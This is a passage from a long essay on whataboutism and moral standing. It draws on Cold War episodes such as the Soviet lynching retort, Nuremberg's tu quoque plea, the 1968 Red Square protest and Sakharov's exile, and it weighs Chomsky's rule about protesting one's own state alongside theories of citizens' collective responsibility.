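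Gaddis's evidence mainly concerns which side was worse overall, but a moral framework also has to apply to the better side's conduct, as another dispute he discussed shows. In 1995 the Smithsonian abandoned a planned exhibition on the atomic bombing of Japan after protests by veterans and members of Congress. The two bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Defenders usually compare them with an invasion of Japan, which might have killed many more. Critics compare them with waiting for the Soviet Union to enter the war, or with telling the Japanese that they could keep their emperor, as the Americans in effect allowed afterwards. Defenders can answer that people were dying under Japanese occupation in China and elsewhere every week the war went on. Both sides can agree that Imperial Japan had a much worse record, but that doesn't help them determine whether the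 bombs were needed.

### The Soviet reply about lynching

From the 1930s, Soviet spokesmen's standard answer to almost any foreign criticism was that Americans lynched Black people. In one of the jokes Soviet citizens made about this, an American asks how much a Soviet engineer earns and, after a long silence, is told that in America they lynch Negroes. Journalists now call this kind of reply whataboutism, because it answers an accusation with "What about you?" Logicians have long called it *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too".

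The Soviet charge about lynching was true. The Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama, recorded 3,446 lynchings of Black Americans between 1882 and 1968, and juries hardly ever convicted the killers. The charge was worthless as an answer to a question about labour camps, since both countries could be guilty, but it still deserved a reply, even though Soviet officials made it for their own purposes.

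In December 1952 the US Justice Department filed a brief supporting the Black families who were challenging segregated schools before the Supreme Court in *Brown v. Board of Education*. The department's lawyers wrote that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and made even friendly nations doubt American devotion to democracy. They included a letter in which Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, described the damage to foreign relations. In May 1954 the justices unanimously ruled school segregation unconstitutional. Their opinion does not mention foreign policy, but the government's Voice of America radio service soon announced the ruling abroad in 34 languages.

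The legal historian Mary Dudziak has argued that embarrassment abroad was one important reason why Washington came to support civil rights. The motive was impure, and a government worried about its image can also try to silence the people who damage it. In 1950 the State Department took away the singer Paul Robeson's passport, partly because he had criticised American racism while abroad. Still, the lawyers of 1952 handled the Soviet accusation better than most governments do. They asked whether it was true and told the court that segregation should end. They did not complain that Moscow had no right to make the accusation, or mention Soviet crimes as though these made segregation more tolerable.

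A counter-accusation can also test whether the accuser means what he says. In *Who are the global terrorists?*, Chomsky calls it a truism that we must apply to ourselves the principles we apply to our antagonists. A few days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Wright (2022) wrote in *In Defense of Whataboutism* that he had felt the same outrage when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and that most of the American foreign policy elite hated to hear the two invasions mentioned together. Anyone who condemns the attack on Ukraine because it broke the UN Charter ought to say the same of the attack on Iraq or explain the difference. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, President Obama did point to a difference, that the United States had not annexed Iraq. This answers the suggestion that the two cases were alike, but it does not justify the invasion of Iraq, which Obama himself had opposed.

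Anyone who applies Chomsky's principle consistently must condemn both states, whereas the Soviet spokesmen who talked about lynching wanted neither condemned. They also ran no risk by denouncing Alabama, unlike the few Soviet citizens who went to Red Square in 1968 to protest their government's invasion of Czechoslovakia.

### Who may cast a stone

In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen examined how a critic who is right may still seem to be the wrong person to make the criticism. He began with a radio interview in which Israel's ambassador to Britain, Zvi Shtauber, said of Palestinian attacks that "nothing can justify the deliberate targeting of innocent civilians". Cohen could accept this principle and still ask whether the ambassador was in a position to condemn the attacks.

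A person accused of wrongdoing usually denies the act or defends it. Cohen pointed out that there are also two ways to discredit the accuser. One is to reply "look who's talking", because the accuser has done something similar or worse. The other is to reply that the accuser is implicated in this very act, for instance because he ordered it, helped with it, or left the accused no reasonable alternative. Cohen thought both replies were available against the Israeli government, which in his view had killed many civilians, given the Palestinians a grievance, and deprived them of other effective ways to pursue it. Supporters of Israel reject that account of the history. Cohen did not claim that his account would make the bombings right, and he thought people with no part in the conflict could condemn them freely.

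The two replies suit different Cold War cases. The Soviet line about lynching was a "look who's talking" reply. If Haslam were right that Brzezinski had tricked Moscow into invading Afghanistan, the Soviet Union could also have replied that Washington was implicated in the invasion it was denouncing. Either way, Afghans could have denounced the invasion, and so could Finland or India.

Philosophers disagree about why hypocrisy should matter, since a true statement stays true when a hypocrite makes it. R. Jay Wallace has suggested that blaming someone commits the blamer to examining his own conduct just as critically. A person who blames others and exempts himself treats his own interests as deserving more protection than theirs. On this view, a state might recover its standing by examining its own conduct. American officials who admitted what had happened at My Lai and punished those responsible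 would have more standing to condemn a Soviet massacre than officials who had covered it up.

A reply to Cohen, also called *Casting the first stone*, applies his argument to his own paper. It points out that the paper was itself a condemnation, and argues that Cohen had no standing to make it because it was ungrounded and motivated by anger. Whether or not this is fair to Cohen, it illustrates a problem with long arguments about standing. Each party can challenge the other's right to speak, and then the right to make that challenge, without anyone returning to the people who died. Standing matters most when someone is asking for trust or obedience, as a government does when it wants allies to join its sanctions, and much less when the question is what happened. The World Court took a similar view of the clean-hands argument in law.

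### "You too" at Nuremberg

The victors of the Second World War faced the same reply when they tried the leading Nazis at Nuremberg in 1945 and 1946. The court's charter covered only crimes committed on behalf of the European Axis powers, and the judges generally refused to hear evidence about Allied crimes. One of the judges came from the Soviet Union, which had invaded Poland in September 1939 in agreement with Germany. In 1940 the Soviet secret police murdered nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them in the forest of Katyn. Soviet prosecutors blamed the Germans for the killings at Katyn. The judges heard witnesses from both sides and left Katyn out of their judgment.

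In October 1945 Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, wrote to President Truman that the Allies were doing some of the things for which they were prosecuting Germans. His examples were French mistreatment of prisoners, Allied plunder, and the Soviet seizure of the Baltic states. None of this excused the defendants. The court was at fault for prosecuting selectively, and the right remedy would have been more trials.

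The reply came closest to succeeding in the case of Admiral Karl Dönitz, the commander of Germany's submarines. The prosecution charged him with sinking merchant ships without warning, contrary to a protocol of 1936. His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, obtained written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. The judges acquitted Dönitz over his attacks on armed British merchant ships, but found that he had broken the law by sinking neutral ships without warning in zones that Germany had declared closed. Citing Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, they said they had not based his sentence on his breaches of the law of submarine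 warfare. They sentenced him to ten years in prison for his other crimes.

Kranzbühler had offered American practice as evidence of what the law was, and had said explicitly that he was not pleading "you too". Since the rules of naval warfare depend partly on what navies do and accept, an enemy's conduct can show that a rule has lapsed or never meant what the prosecutor says. This argument works only for rules that states make by their behaviour, so it could not show that drowning a neutral crew was harmless, however many ships both sides sank.

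The judges did not fully accept Kranzbühler's argument, since they still held that Dönitz had acted illegally. Their decision makes most sense as a matter of fairness in punishment. It would have been unjust to imprison a German for something that an American admiral had openly done and would never answer for. On this reading, the enemy's wrong limited how the court could fairly punish Dönitz but did not reduce his responsibility for the sinkings.

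A similar scruple probably kept some charges out of court. Telford Taylor, one of the American prosecutors, later wrote that nobody was charged over the bombing of cities because both sides had done it, and the Allies more successfully. The plea did more harm here, because it left the law unclear for decades about one of the deadliest practices of the war. Later courts have rejected the plea more firmly. In 2000 the UN tribunal for Yugoslavia, trying Bosnian Croats for the murder of Muslim villagers, held that an enemy's atrocities are no defence, because the duty to spare civilians does not depend on whether the other side does the same.

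### How well whataboutism persuades

Governments presumably keep using this poor argument because it sometimes works. The political scientists Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin tested its effect on Americans in two survey experiments, published in 2024. In the first, conducted in August and September 2021, 2,452 adults read two invented news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government had secretly given 60 million dollars to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, it had mistreated refugees in detention centres. In both, the United States condemned the foreign government and threatened to punish it. Chow and Levin randomly varied whether that government was Russia, Turkey or Germany, and how it replied.

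Some readers learned that the government had declined to comment, and others that it had denied the charge. The rest read one of three counter-accusations. It might concern something similar that the United States was still doing, such as funding its preferred candidates abroad or detaining migrants in bad conditions. It might concern something similar from long ago, such as the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War. Or it might concern something unrelated, the torture of terrorism suspects. Participants then rated their approval of the American government's conduct and their support for sanctions. Compared with "no comment", the replies had these effects:

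| Counter-accusation | Fall in approval of US conduct | Fall in support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | 18 points | 10 points |
| Similar but long ago | 13 points | 9 points |
| Unrelated | 7 points | No significant change |

The old Soviet habit of answering every criticism by bringing up lynching was therefore probably less effective than a closer comparison would have been. Chow and Levin were surprised to find that it hardly mattered which country made the counter-accusation. One from Russia lowered approval by 21 points and one from Germany by 22, although most Americans liked Germany much better. Chow and Levin suggest that this is because the reply is about people's own country, which they can judge without trusting the country that makes it.

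They also tried to find out why approval fell. About 32 per cent of the effect came from doubts that the American government was sincerely committed to democracy or human rights, 12 per cent from doubts that the United States was the right country to police others, and only 5 per cent from a belief that the two countries were morally equivalent. These percentages depend on statistical assumptions that are hard to check, but they suggest that Kirkpatrick feared the wrong reaction, since her listeners were more likely to decide that the United States was hypocritical than that the Soviet Union was just as good.

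The experiments were designed to measure persuasion, not the quality of the argument. Every version of the story presented the foreign government as guilty, so its counter-accusation changed nothing about what it had done. Chow and Levin also told readers that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the charges against the United States, so the results do not show how well false charges would work. The drop in approval was not necessarily a mistake. Someone can think that meddling in a French election is wrong and also disapprove of a government that condemns it while doing the same. The drop in support for sanctions is more troubling, because a country's hypocrisy does not make another country's victims less deserving of protection, though a person might reasonably doubt that a hypocritical government would apply sanctions fairly.

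In January 2022 Chow and Levin surveyed 3,200 more Americans to test whether the government could repair the damage by replying to the counter-accusation. In the election story no reply helped, including the claim that American meddling had promoted democracy. In the refugee story, dismissing the counter-accusation as a distraction did not help either, but citing the number of refugees the United States had taken in recovered 8 points of approval. The most effective reply, which recovered 11 points, was for American officials to admit the mistreatment and say they had taken steps to address it.

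## Red Square in 1968 and the rule of protesting one's own state first

In Chow and Levin's surveys, American officials limited the damage best by admitting what their country had done. Governments seldom admit a wrong while it is still going on, so citizens usually have to speak up first, and some are punished for it. On the night of 20 August 1968, the Soviet Union and four of its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, where the communist leader Alexander Dubček had relaxed censorship. At noon on 25 August, eight people sat down in Red Square and held up banners against the invasion.

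### The protest and the trial

The poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya had brought her three-month-old son to the protest. She described it in a letter to foreign newspapers, which she also published as *Red Square at Noon* (1968) in the Chronicle of Current Events, the underground journal she had founded. Men in plain clothes ran at the group, shouting that the protesters were all Jews. They tore away the banners, one of which read "For your freedom and for ours", knocked out Viktor Fainberg's teeth and hit Pavel Litvinov in the face with a heavy bag. The others persuaded Tatiana Baeva, 21, to say she had been there by accident, and the police let her go.

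In October a Moscow court tried five of the others for disturbing public order and slandering the Soviet system. According to the Chronicle of Current Events' *Red Square demonstrators on trial* (1968), five prosecution witnesses came from the same military unit but claimed to have been in the square that day by chance. Another said he had walked out of a department store that was always closed on Sundays. The seven paid as follows:

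| Protester | Occupation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pavel Litvinov | Physicist | Five years' exile in a remote region |
| Larisa Bogoraz | Philologist | Four years' exile |
| Konstantin Babitsky | Linguist | Three years' exile |
| Vladimir Dremlyuga | Worker | Three years in a labour camp |
| Vadim Delaunay | Poet | Two years and ten months in a labour camp |
| Viktor Fainberg | Art specialist | Five years in psychiatric hospitals |
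| Natalya Gorbanevskaya | Poet | Arrest in 1969, then a psychiatric hospital |

Officials seem to have decided some of the outcome in advance. The Bukovsky Archive's *25 August Red Square demonstrators* (2020) reproduces a memorandum dated 5 September, a month before the trial. It proposed exile for Bogoraz and Litvinov, a lenient sentence by the standard of such trials, because imprisoning them would be inexpedient. Litvinov's grandfather had been Stalin's foreign minister, and the day before the memorandum a senior politician had appealed to Brezhnev at the request of Litvinov's grandmother.

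The court had shut out Western reporters, but they obtained copies of two defendants' final statements, and Time printed them. Bogoraz said she had hoped public figures would speak out, but they had not. She said keeping silent would have meant joining those who supported the invasion, and she would then have had to consider herself "responsible for the error of our government". She was thinking of the people who kept silent under Stalin.

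When a government counts silence as consent, a person who keeps quiet adds a little to its claim that everyone agrees. In this way, even a philologist who said nothing could share responsibility for the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Soviet officials were holding workplace meetings to produce unanimous votes of approval, and newspapers reported that Czechs were greeting the troops with flowers. Even people who never went near Red Square could be punished for withholding approval. The Chronicle of Current Events' *Red Square Demonstration* (1970) records that a university lecturer who voted against one of these resolutions lost her job, and that a man who abstained eventually lost his.

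The American general who defended the bombing of enemy cities condemned other people for their silence, while Bogoraz drew a conclusion only about what she herself had to do.

The Soviet army stayed in Czechoslovakia until 1991 despite the protest, and the dissidents lost some influence because of it. In January 1968 Bogoraz and Litvinov had written an appeal to world opinion about an unfair trial, and foreign radio stations interrupted their Russian programmes to read it out, as Eurozine's *1968 in Moscow* recounts. According to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, thousands of Soviet citizens learned from these broadcasts that people were openly defending human rights. Well-known activists therefore urged Bogoraz not to risk her freedom in August. If she had cared only about results, she might well have taken their advice.

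Gorbanevskaya said she wanted to show that not every Soviet citizen agreed with violence done in the people's name, and she hoped that the Czechs and Slovaks would hear of the protest. They did, and in 1990 Prague made seven of the protesters honorary citizens. In February 1969, after the Czech student Jan Palach had burned himself to death in protest, the Soviet dissidents Petr Grigorenko and Ivan Yakhimovich wrote that all Soviet people shared the blame for his death, by approving the intervention, justifying it "or simply by our silence".

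Another leaflet asked readers in Moscow to imagine that Chinese and Albanian communists, who accused the Soviet party of betraying the revolution, had sent tanks to rescue the revolution. Chomsky would later call this test a truism, but people in Moscow could go to prison for applying it.

### Sakharov in Gorky

Andrei Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb before he became the country's best-known dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In January 1980 he called for Soviet troops to leave Afghanistan, perhaps to be replaced by a United Nations force. In *Years in Exile*, he recalls walking an American television crew out after an interview on 17 January and finding an unusual number of KGB agents outside, one of whom openly acknowledged their presence when he remarked on it.

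On 22 January 1980 police stopped the car taking Sakharov to work. An official read him a decree cancelling his state honours and told him he had to live in Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. He could not leave the city, meet foreigners, or telephone his children abroad. Police and KGB officers guarded his building around the clock. In *Statement of January 27, 1980* (Sakharov 1980), he asked for a public trial and wrote that he did not need "a gilded cage". No court tried him, and he stayed in Gorky until December 1986, when Gorbachev let him return to Moscow.

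Sakharov thought that his condemnation of the war was the main reason for his exile. Sources close to his family told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Despite exile, Sakharov urges Olympic boycott*, that the trigger was a statement against the war that he had signed the day before the police came. But the decree was dated 8 January, according to the Chronicle of Current Events' *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (1980). If that date is genuine, officials had prepared at least part of the punishment before both the television interview and the signature. The news agency TASS accused him of asking "reactionary circles in imperialist states" to interfere in Soviet affairs.

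### Chomsky's rule

Two years before the Red Square protest, Noam Chomsky, then known mainly as a linguist, gave a talk at Harvard about the duties of scholars during the Vietnam War. A version appeared in the New York Review of Books in 1967 as *The Responsibility of Intellectuals*. It begins with the essayist Dwight Macdonald, who asked after the Second World War how far the German and Japanese peoples were responsible for their governments' atrocities, and then put the same question to the British and Americans about the bombing of cities.

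Chomsky argued that intellectuals have a heavier responsibility than ordinary people because they have leisure, training, access to information and, in the West, freedom to speak. He thought they should use these advantages to tell the truth and expose lies, and he criticized the historian Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to Kennedy, for failing to do so. In 1965 Schlesinger admitted that he had lied to the press about the Bay of Pigs invasion, then praised the New York Times for holding back what it knew. Chomsky also remarked that the loudest protesters in the Soviet Union were mostly physicists, writers and others far from power. The group that protested in Red Square in 1968 included a physicist, two poets, a linguist and a philologist.

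Chomsky later turned this into a rule about whose crimes to protest. The passage, which websites usually reproduce without a source, appears to come from *On Power and Ideology* (1987), a book of five lectures he gave in Managua in March 1986, during the contra war and three months before the World Court's judgment. He said he was mainly concerned with his own state's violence because it happened to be "the larger component of international violence" and, much more importantly, because he could do something about it. Even if the United States were responsible for only 2 per cent of the world's violence, he said, he would be primarily responsible for that 2 per cent. He added that denouncing someone else's atrocities has about as much ethical value as denouncing atrocities of the eighteenth century.

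Chomsky bases the rule on influence, since he says that the value of an action depends on its "anticipated and predictable consequences". But when he calls himself "primarily responsible" for the 2 per cent, he also seems to mean that he is complicit in it, because he pays taxes for it and officials he can vote for or against carry it out in his name. For an American in 1986, influence and complicity led to the same conclusion, which may be why he did not separate them. They lead to different conclusions in at least three kinds of case.

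Bogoraz had almost no influence over the Soviet army, but she thought she would be complicit if she said nothing. Avoiding complicity was a strong reason to protest, though if only her influence had mattered, she probably should have protected her freedom and kept writing appeals.

A foreign banker who could delay a loan to a dictator may have a great deal of influence over him without being complicit in anything the dictator does. If the duty to protest rests on influence, the banker should use his, even if his own government has committed crimes that he can do nothing about.

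No one can change past wrongs, but people who were complicit in them may still owe the victims redress. An American who had supported the bombing of Cambodia could not undo it in 1986, but could still press Washington to pay for clearing unexploded bombs. Chomsky's comparison with the eighteenth century is right about denouncing past wrongs, but it would be wrong if applied to compensating for them.

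In practice, Chomsky has mostly chosen which state to criticize by whether his audience can influence it. In *The Powerful Already Know the Truth*, he describes to Shanmugathas arriving in Toronto and telling a Canadian radio host that he had landed at the "war criminal airport". The airport is named after Lester Pearson, the prime minister who, by Chomsky's account, had approved of American plans to bomb North Vietnam with conventional weapons. Chomsky is not Canadian and had no part in what Pearson did, but he criticized Canada to Canadians because they could do something about their own state's conduct.

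### What 2 per cent would require

The rule depends on how much more influence a campaigner has at home than abroad, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the world's states kill 100,000 people a year in foreign wars, and that the campaigner's own state kills 2,000 of them. A year of campaigning at home would reduce that state's killing by 1 per cent, saving 20 people. A year of campaigning against other states' violence would reduce it by a smaller percentage, because foreign governments listen to the campaigner less.

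| Influence at home compared with influence abroad | Lives saved by campaigning at home | Lives saved by campaigning abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times greater | 20 | 98 |
| 49 times greater | 20 | 20 |
| 100 times greater | 20 | About 10 |

If *h* is the fraction of violence that a given effort prevents at home and *f* the fraction it prevents abroad, campaigning at home saves more lives only when 2*h* is greater than 98*f*, or *h* is more than 49 times *f*. Such a ratio is quite possible, since an American voter has a representative in Congress and, in 1986, had no say in the Politburo.

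But a campaigner can target one foreign state instead of all foreign violence. If that state commits 30,000 of the killings, campaigning at home prevents more killings only if the campaigner has more than 15 times as much influence there as over the foreign state. The calculation also assumes that effort reduces violence by a steady percentage, whereas campaigns usually succeed or fail over one shipment of aircraft or one vote in a legislature. A better way to choose between two campaigns is to compare what each is likely to prevent. The two states' shares of world violence are only a rough guide to that.

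A state's share of the world's violence therefore matters more than Chomsky's wording implies. If a state commits half of that violence, the rule holds as long as its citizens have more influence at home than abroad, but if it commits 2 per cent, they need much more influence at home.

### Weber on the guilt documents

In January 1919 Weber criticised Germans who believed that truthfulness required them to publish every document about the war's origins, especially those that blamed Germany. He was probably thinking of Kurt Eisner, the socialist premier of Bavaria, who had released extracts from diplomatic reports two months earlier. Weber thought that one-sided publication had led to one-sided, unconditional confessions of guilt, and that the resulting abuse and passion would obscure the truth. He believed that only a thorough investigation by people with no stake in the answer could help,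 and that a nation might need decades to repair the damage done by anything less.

Chomsky cannot easily dismiss Weber's objection, because he too says that we should judge actions by their predictable consequences. A critic who can foresee that an enemy will use his evidence to impose a harsher peace, or to justify its own crimes, has to count that among the consequences of his criticism.

Still, Weber was writing about a war that had ended, when documents could no longer save anyone from it and the victors were about to set the terms. During a war, a true but one-sided account may help to stop the killing, and an impartial investigation could take longer than the war. An American in 1971 could read Washington's secret papers on Vietnam but not Hanoi's. Ellsberg, who had helped to draft Kennedy's question about the war plans, gave the American papers to the press that year. Chomsky recalls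 that Ellsberg held back the part on negotiations to avoid interfering with the peace talks. Holding that part back was a way to publish one side's documents and still take responsibility for the foreseeable results.

A government can also claim that any criticism helps its enemies, as TASS did about Sakharov. The claim was partly true, since American officials gladly quoted him, but that gave Soviet leaders no reason to keep bombing Afghan villages.

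### Dissidents who wanted outside pressure

Soviet dissidents asked foreigners for the kind of attention that Chomsky's rule appears to discourage. The statement Sakharov signed in January 1980 urged people of every occupation, in all countries, to press for the withdrawal from Afghanistan that the UN General Assembly had demanded. He telephoned from Gorky to add the words "sportsmen and sports lovers", alluding to the Moscow Olympics. He had also told American viewers that he supported a boycott of the Games and Carter's sanctions, according to the Macau Daily Times (2026). In the 1970s, many Russian émigrés tried to strengthen the resolve of Western governments, which they feared would give in to Moscow, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *Too Few?*.

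Foreign attention sometimes helped Soviet dissidents. At his 1972 trial, Vladimir Bukovsky told the court that the KGB had wanted psychiatrists to declare him insane, and in *Final Words* he credited public outcry with preventing it. Sakharov considered himself lucky to have been heard, and asked people not to forget less famous prisoners. But some observers in Moscow told the Monitor that the authorities dared to exile Sakharov because relations with the West were already so bad that they had little to lose. The Olympic boycott did not get Soviet troops out of Afghanistan either.

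These cases are a problem only for a strict version of Chomsky's rule. A letter to a Soviet hospital director was little trouble for an English doctor and might keep a sane man out of a locked ward. If influence is the test, the doctor should write it. Chomsky could reply that in 1980 nearly every American politician and newspaper was already condemning the Soviet Union, so one more American critic would add less there than on a subject nobody mentioned. That is a good argument about how to use one's time, but it depends on what other people are doing, not on which state is one's own.

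Chomsky tried to visit Dubček after the invasion, but the Czechoslovak authorities refused him a visa. In *Interview with Noam Chomsky* (2019) he complains that former dissidents in Eastern Europe often bitterly condemn people who criticise the United States. These dissidents had reason to be grateful for American pressure on Moscow, but a Timorese or Nicaraguan dissident would have seen Washington much as they had seen the Kremlin.

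### Whether the United States was the most violent state

Chomsky's first reason, that his own state was responsible for most of the world's violence, is disputable. The two deadliest international wars in 1986 were probably the Iran-Iraq War and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The contra war killed tens of thousands, far fewer than either. Over the whole Cold War, the comparison between the United States and the Soviet Union is closer, for the same reasons that made the Oxford motion hard to judge.

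The rule would hold even if the premise were false, which is why Chomsky mentioned 2 per cent. But someone who hears year after year that the United States commits most of the world's violence may come to believe it simply because it is repeated. Chomsky did condemn Soviet invasions. In remarks on chomsky.info, he compared the American war in South Vietnam to the Soviet war in Afghanistan, saying that each power had set up a government and then accepted its invitation.

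### Cambodia, East Timor and the facts

A critic who concentrates on his own state's crimes may begin to doubt its enemies' crimes, since his government usually publicises them. Critics accused Chomsky of this over Cambodia. In *The Political Economy of Human Rights* (1979), he and the economist Edward Herman compared the Khmer Rouge's killings with Indonesia's in East Timor, which took place in the same region over the same years and killed a comparable share of the population. Herman and Chomsky argued that American newspapers wrote constantly about Cambodia, where an enemy was responsible, and almost ignored Timor, where an ally was killing people with American weapons.

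A documentary about Chomsky, *Manufacturing Consent* (1992), later measured this. Between 1975 and 1979, entries in the New York Times's index took up 1,175 column inches for Cambodia and 70 for Timor, a ratio of about 17 to 1. Current estimates of the dead, 1.7 million Cambodians and at least 102,800 Timorese, are in about the same ratio. So the newspaper gave each death roughly the same space, though nobody could have known that then. The comparison still supports Chomsky in one respect. American readers could do much more about Timor than about Cambodia, and if newspapers should inform citizens about what their own government is doing, equal space per death was too little for Timor.

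Herman and Chomsky did worse when they assessed the evidence about Cambodia. They warned that refugees' accounts needed careful handling, that reporters had printed invented quotations, and that some estimates of the dead were far too high. Several of these points were correct, but Herman and Chomsky also gave weight to low estimates. Ponchaud's book on the Khmer Rouge, which they had called serious, gave a truer picture of the regime than those estimates did.

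In November 1980 the social theorist Steven Lukes argued in the Times Higher Education Supplement that Chomsky had helped to obscure the truth about Pol Pot and had betrayed the responsibility of intellectuals, a duty Chomsky himself had made famous. Chomsky answered that his work compared Cambodia with East Timor and that Lukes had ignored East Timor. The complaint was fair, but newspapers' neglect of East Timor was not evidence about whether Cambodian refugees were telling the truth.

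The journalist Christopher Hitchens defended Chomsky in a 1985 essay, "The Chorus and Cassandra". He argued that Herman and Chomsky had been doing the necessary but delicate work of separating evidence from interpretation after a war in which American officials had lied on a large scale. He also found that some critics had misrepresented what they wrote. Guernica reports that Chomsky calls the accusation that they supported the Khmer Rouge a distortion of his views. Hitchens's essay refutes that accusation, but it does not show that they judged the evidence well.

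Chomsky has conceded little since. In *Simple Truths, Hard Problems* (2005), he again cited American intelligence estimates from before the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia, which put the dead in "the tens or hundreds of thousands". He wrote that early charges of genocide had involved fabrication on a scale "that would have impressed Stalin" and were only becoming plausible by the end of 1978. By then most of the victims were dead, and the true toll was several times higher than the intelligence estimates.

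In the same lecture he went beyond his truism about equal standards and asked for stricter ones at home. That is a sound principle for judging conduct, but evidence should be judged by equal standards. A writer may reasonably publish ten articles on his own state's crimes for every one on an enemy's, provided he doubts a refugee fleeing the enemy's army no more than one fleeing his own. Lukes's criticism shows that a person can hold his own state to stricter standards and still judge evidence unequally.

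### What citizens owe for acts they did not choose

Chomsky's rule relies partly on complicity, so it matters whether ordinary citizens share responsibility for what their state does. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers addressed this in lectures at Heidelberg in the winter after the Second World War, published as *The Question of German Guilt* (1946). His wife was Jewish, and the Nazis had removed him from his chair in 1937. He distinguished four kinds of guilt:

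| Kind of guilt | What it is for | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Breaking the law | A court |
| Political | Being a citizen of a state that did wrong | The victors |
| Moral | One's own conduct, including going along out of fear or convenience | One's conscience, and friends |
| Metaphysical | Failing in solidarity with other human beings, for example by surviving while others were murdered | God |

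Political guilt in Jaspers's sense is what lawyers would call liability. He thought all Germans, including those who had hated the Nazi state, had to bear the consequences of its acts, because people are jointly responsible for how they are governed. He denied that a whole people could be guilty of a crime or morally guilty. Bogoraz's reason for going to Red Square falls under moral guilt, while Grigorenko and Yakhimovich, who held all Soviet people partly to blame for a student's suicide, came closer to Jaspers's idea of metaphysical guilt.

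Jaspers does not explain well why someone who opposed a dictatorship should be held liable for what it did. Political philosophers have since offered more exact accounts, but they disagree with one another.

Anna Stilz, in "Collective Responsibility and the State" (2011), argues that citizens should help repair their state's wrongs if the state has a genuine claim to act for them. A state has that claim when it protects basic rights under laws its citizens could accept as their own. Citizens who voted against a wrongful war then share the cost of repair, though not the blame. American opponents of the Vietnam War would therefore have to help compensate Vietnamese families. Soviet citizens would owe nothing on this basis, since their state had no genuine claim to act for them.

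Avia Pasternak looks instead at what citizens do. In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), she argues that people take part in their state together when they pay its taxes, obey its laws and see themselves as members, much as Kutz's airmen took part in bombing Dresden. If they do so willingly, the government may fairly spread the cost of its wrongs among them all, including those who disagreed. People who take part only because they have no alternative should not pay in the same way. Her test gives a mixed answer for the Soviet Union, where many citizens were proud of their country and others wanted to leave and could not.

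Holly Lawford-Smith's *Not in Their Name* (2019) argues that the state as an agent consists of the government and its officials, and that ordinary citizens are not members of it in the way that would make them culpable. One vote changes almost nothing, and taxes are compulsory. On her view, protesters who say "not in our name" are right, but this would be true even if they didn't protest. Her argument undermines the case for Chomsky's rule based on complicity, but not the case based on influence, because a person can have a duty to help stop a wrong she has no share in.

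If citizens owed nothing, however, Kuwaitis whose homes Saddam Hussein's army destroyed in 1990 would have had to bear the cost themselves or ask strangers to. Iraq instead paid about 52 billion dollars out of its oil revenue. It finished only in 2022, nineteen years after Saddam's fall, so Iraqis who were children under his rule paid for a war they could not have prevented. Stilz's theory would spare them, unlike Jaspers's. The best defence of making Iraqis pay is probably that the money came from a public fund that Saddam had also used for the war, but this defence is weaker when the payments cut into food and medicine.

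Dictatorship also reduces how much we can blame citizens for silence. On Kaiserman's account, responsibility requires contribution, control and knowledge, and a police state reduces all three. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, for example, foreign communist newspapers vanished from Moscow's kiosks and the authorities began jamming foreign radio. In the Afghanistan statement of January 1980, the signatories criticized the Soviet leaders on these grounds, writing that people in the Soviet Union had "neither truthful information nor the right to express their opinion", and that the lack of such rights allowed the leadership to start wars without any control.

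The risk of punishment is a further excuse for not protesting. An American who marched against the Vietnam War usually risked little, though some marchers went to jail. A young man in Leningrad got three years in a camp for writing a slogan against the invasion on a statue. We can therefore blame an American who knew about the bombing and did nothing much more readily than a Russian who was silent about the invasion. People who had written the lies, or voted at a meeting to expel a colleague, had less excuse than those who only sat through the meeting.

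Ignorance was never a complete excuse, because some people did find out. In March 1980 two schoolchildren got past the police guard at Sakharov's building in Gorky. They told him they did not believe the newspapers and had come to learn the truth. They talked to him for half an hour, and the police then held them for several hours. Most adults in Gorky could have guessed as much as those children did, but they had jobs and families to lose. The excuse is harder to accept from Soviet scientists with access to foreign journals. Their academy's governing board condemned Sakharov in Pravda a week after his exile.
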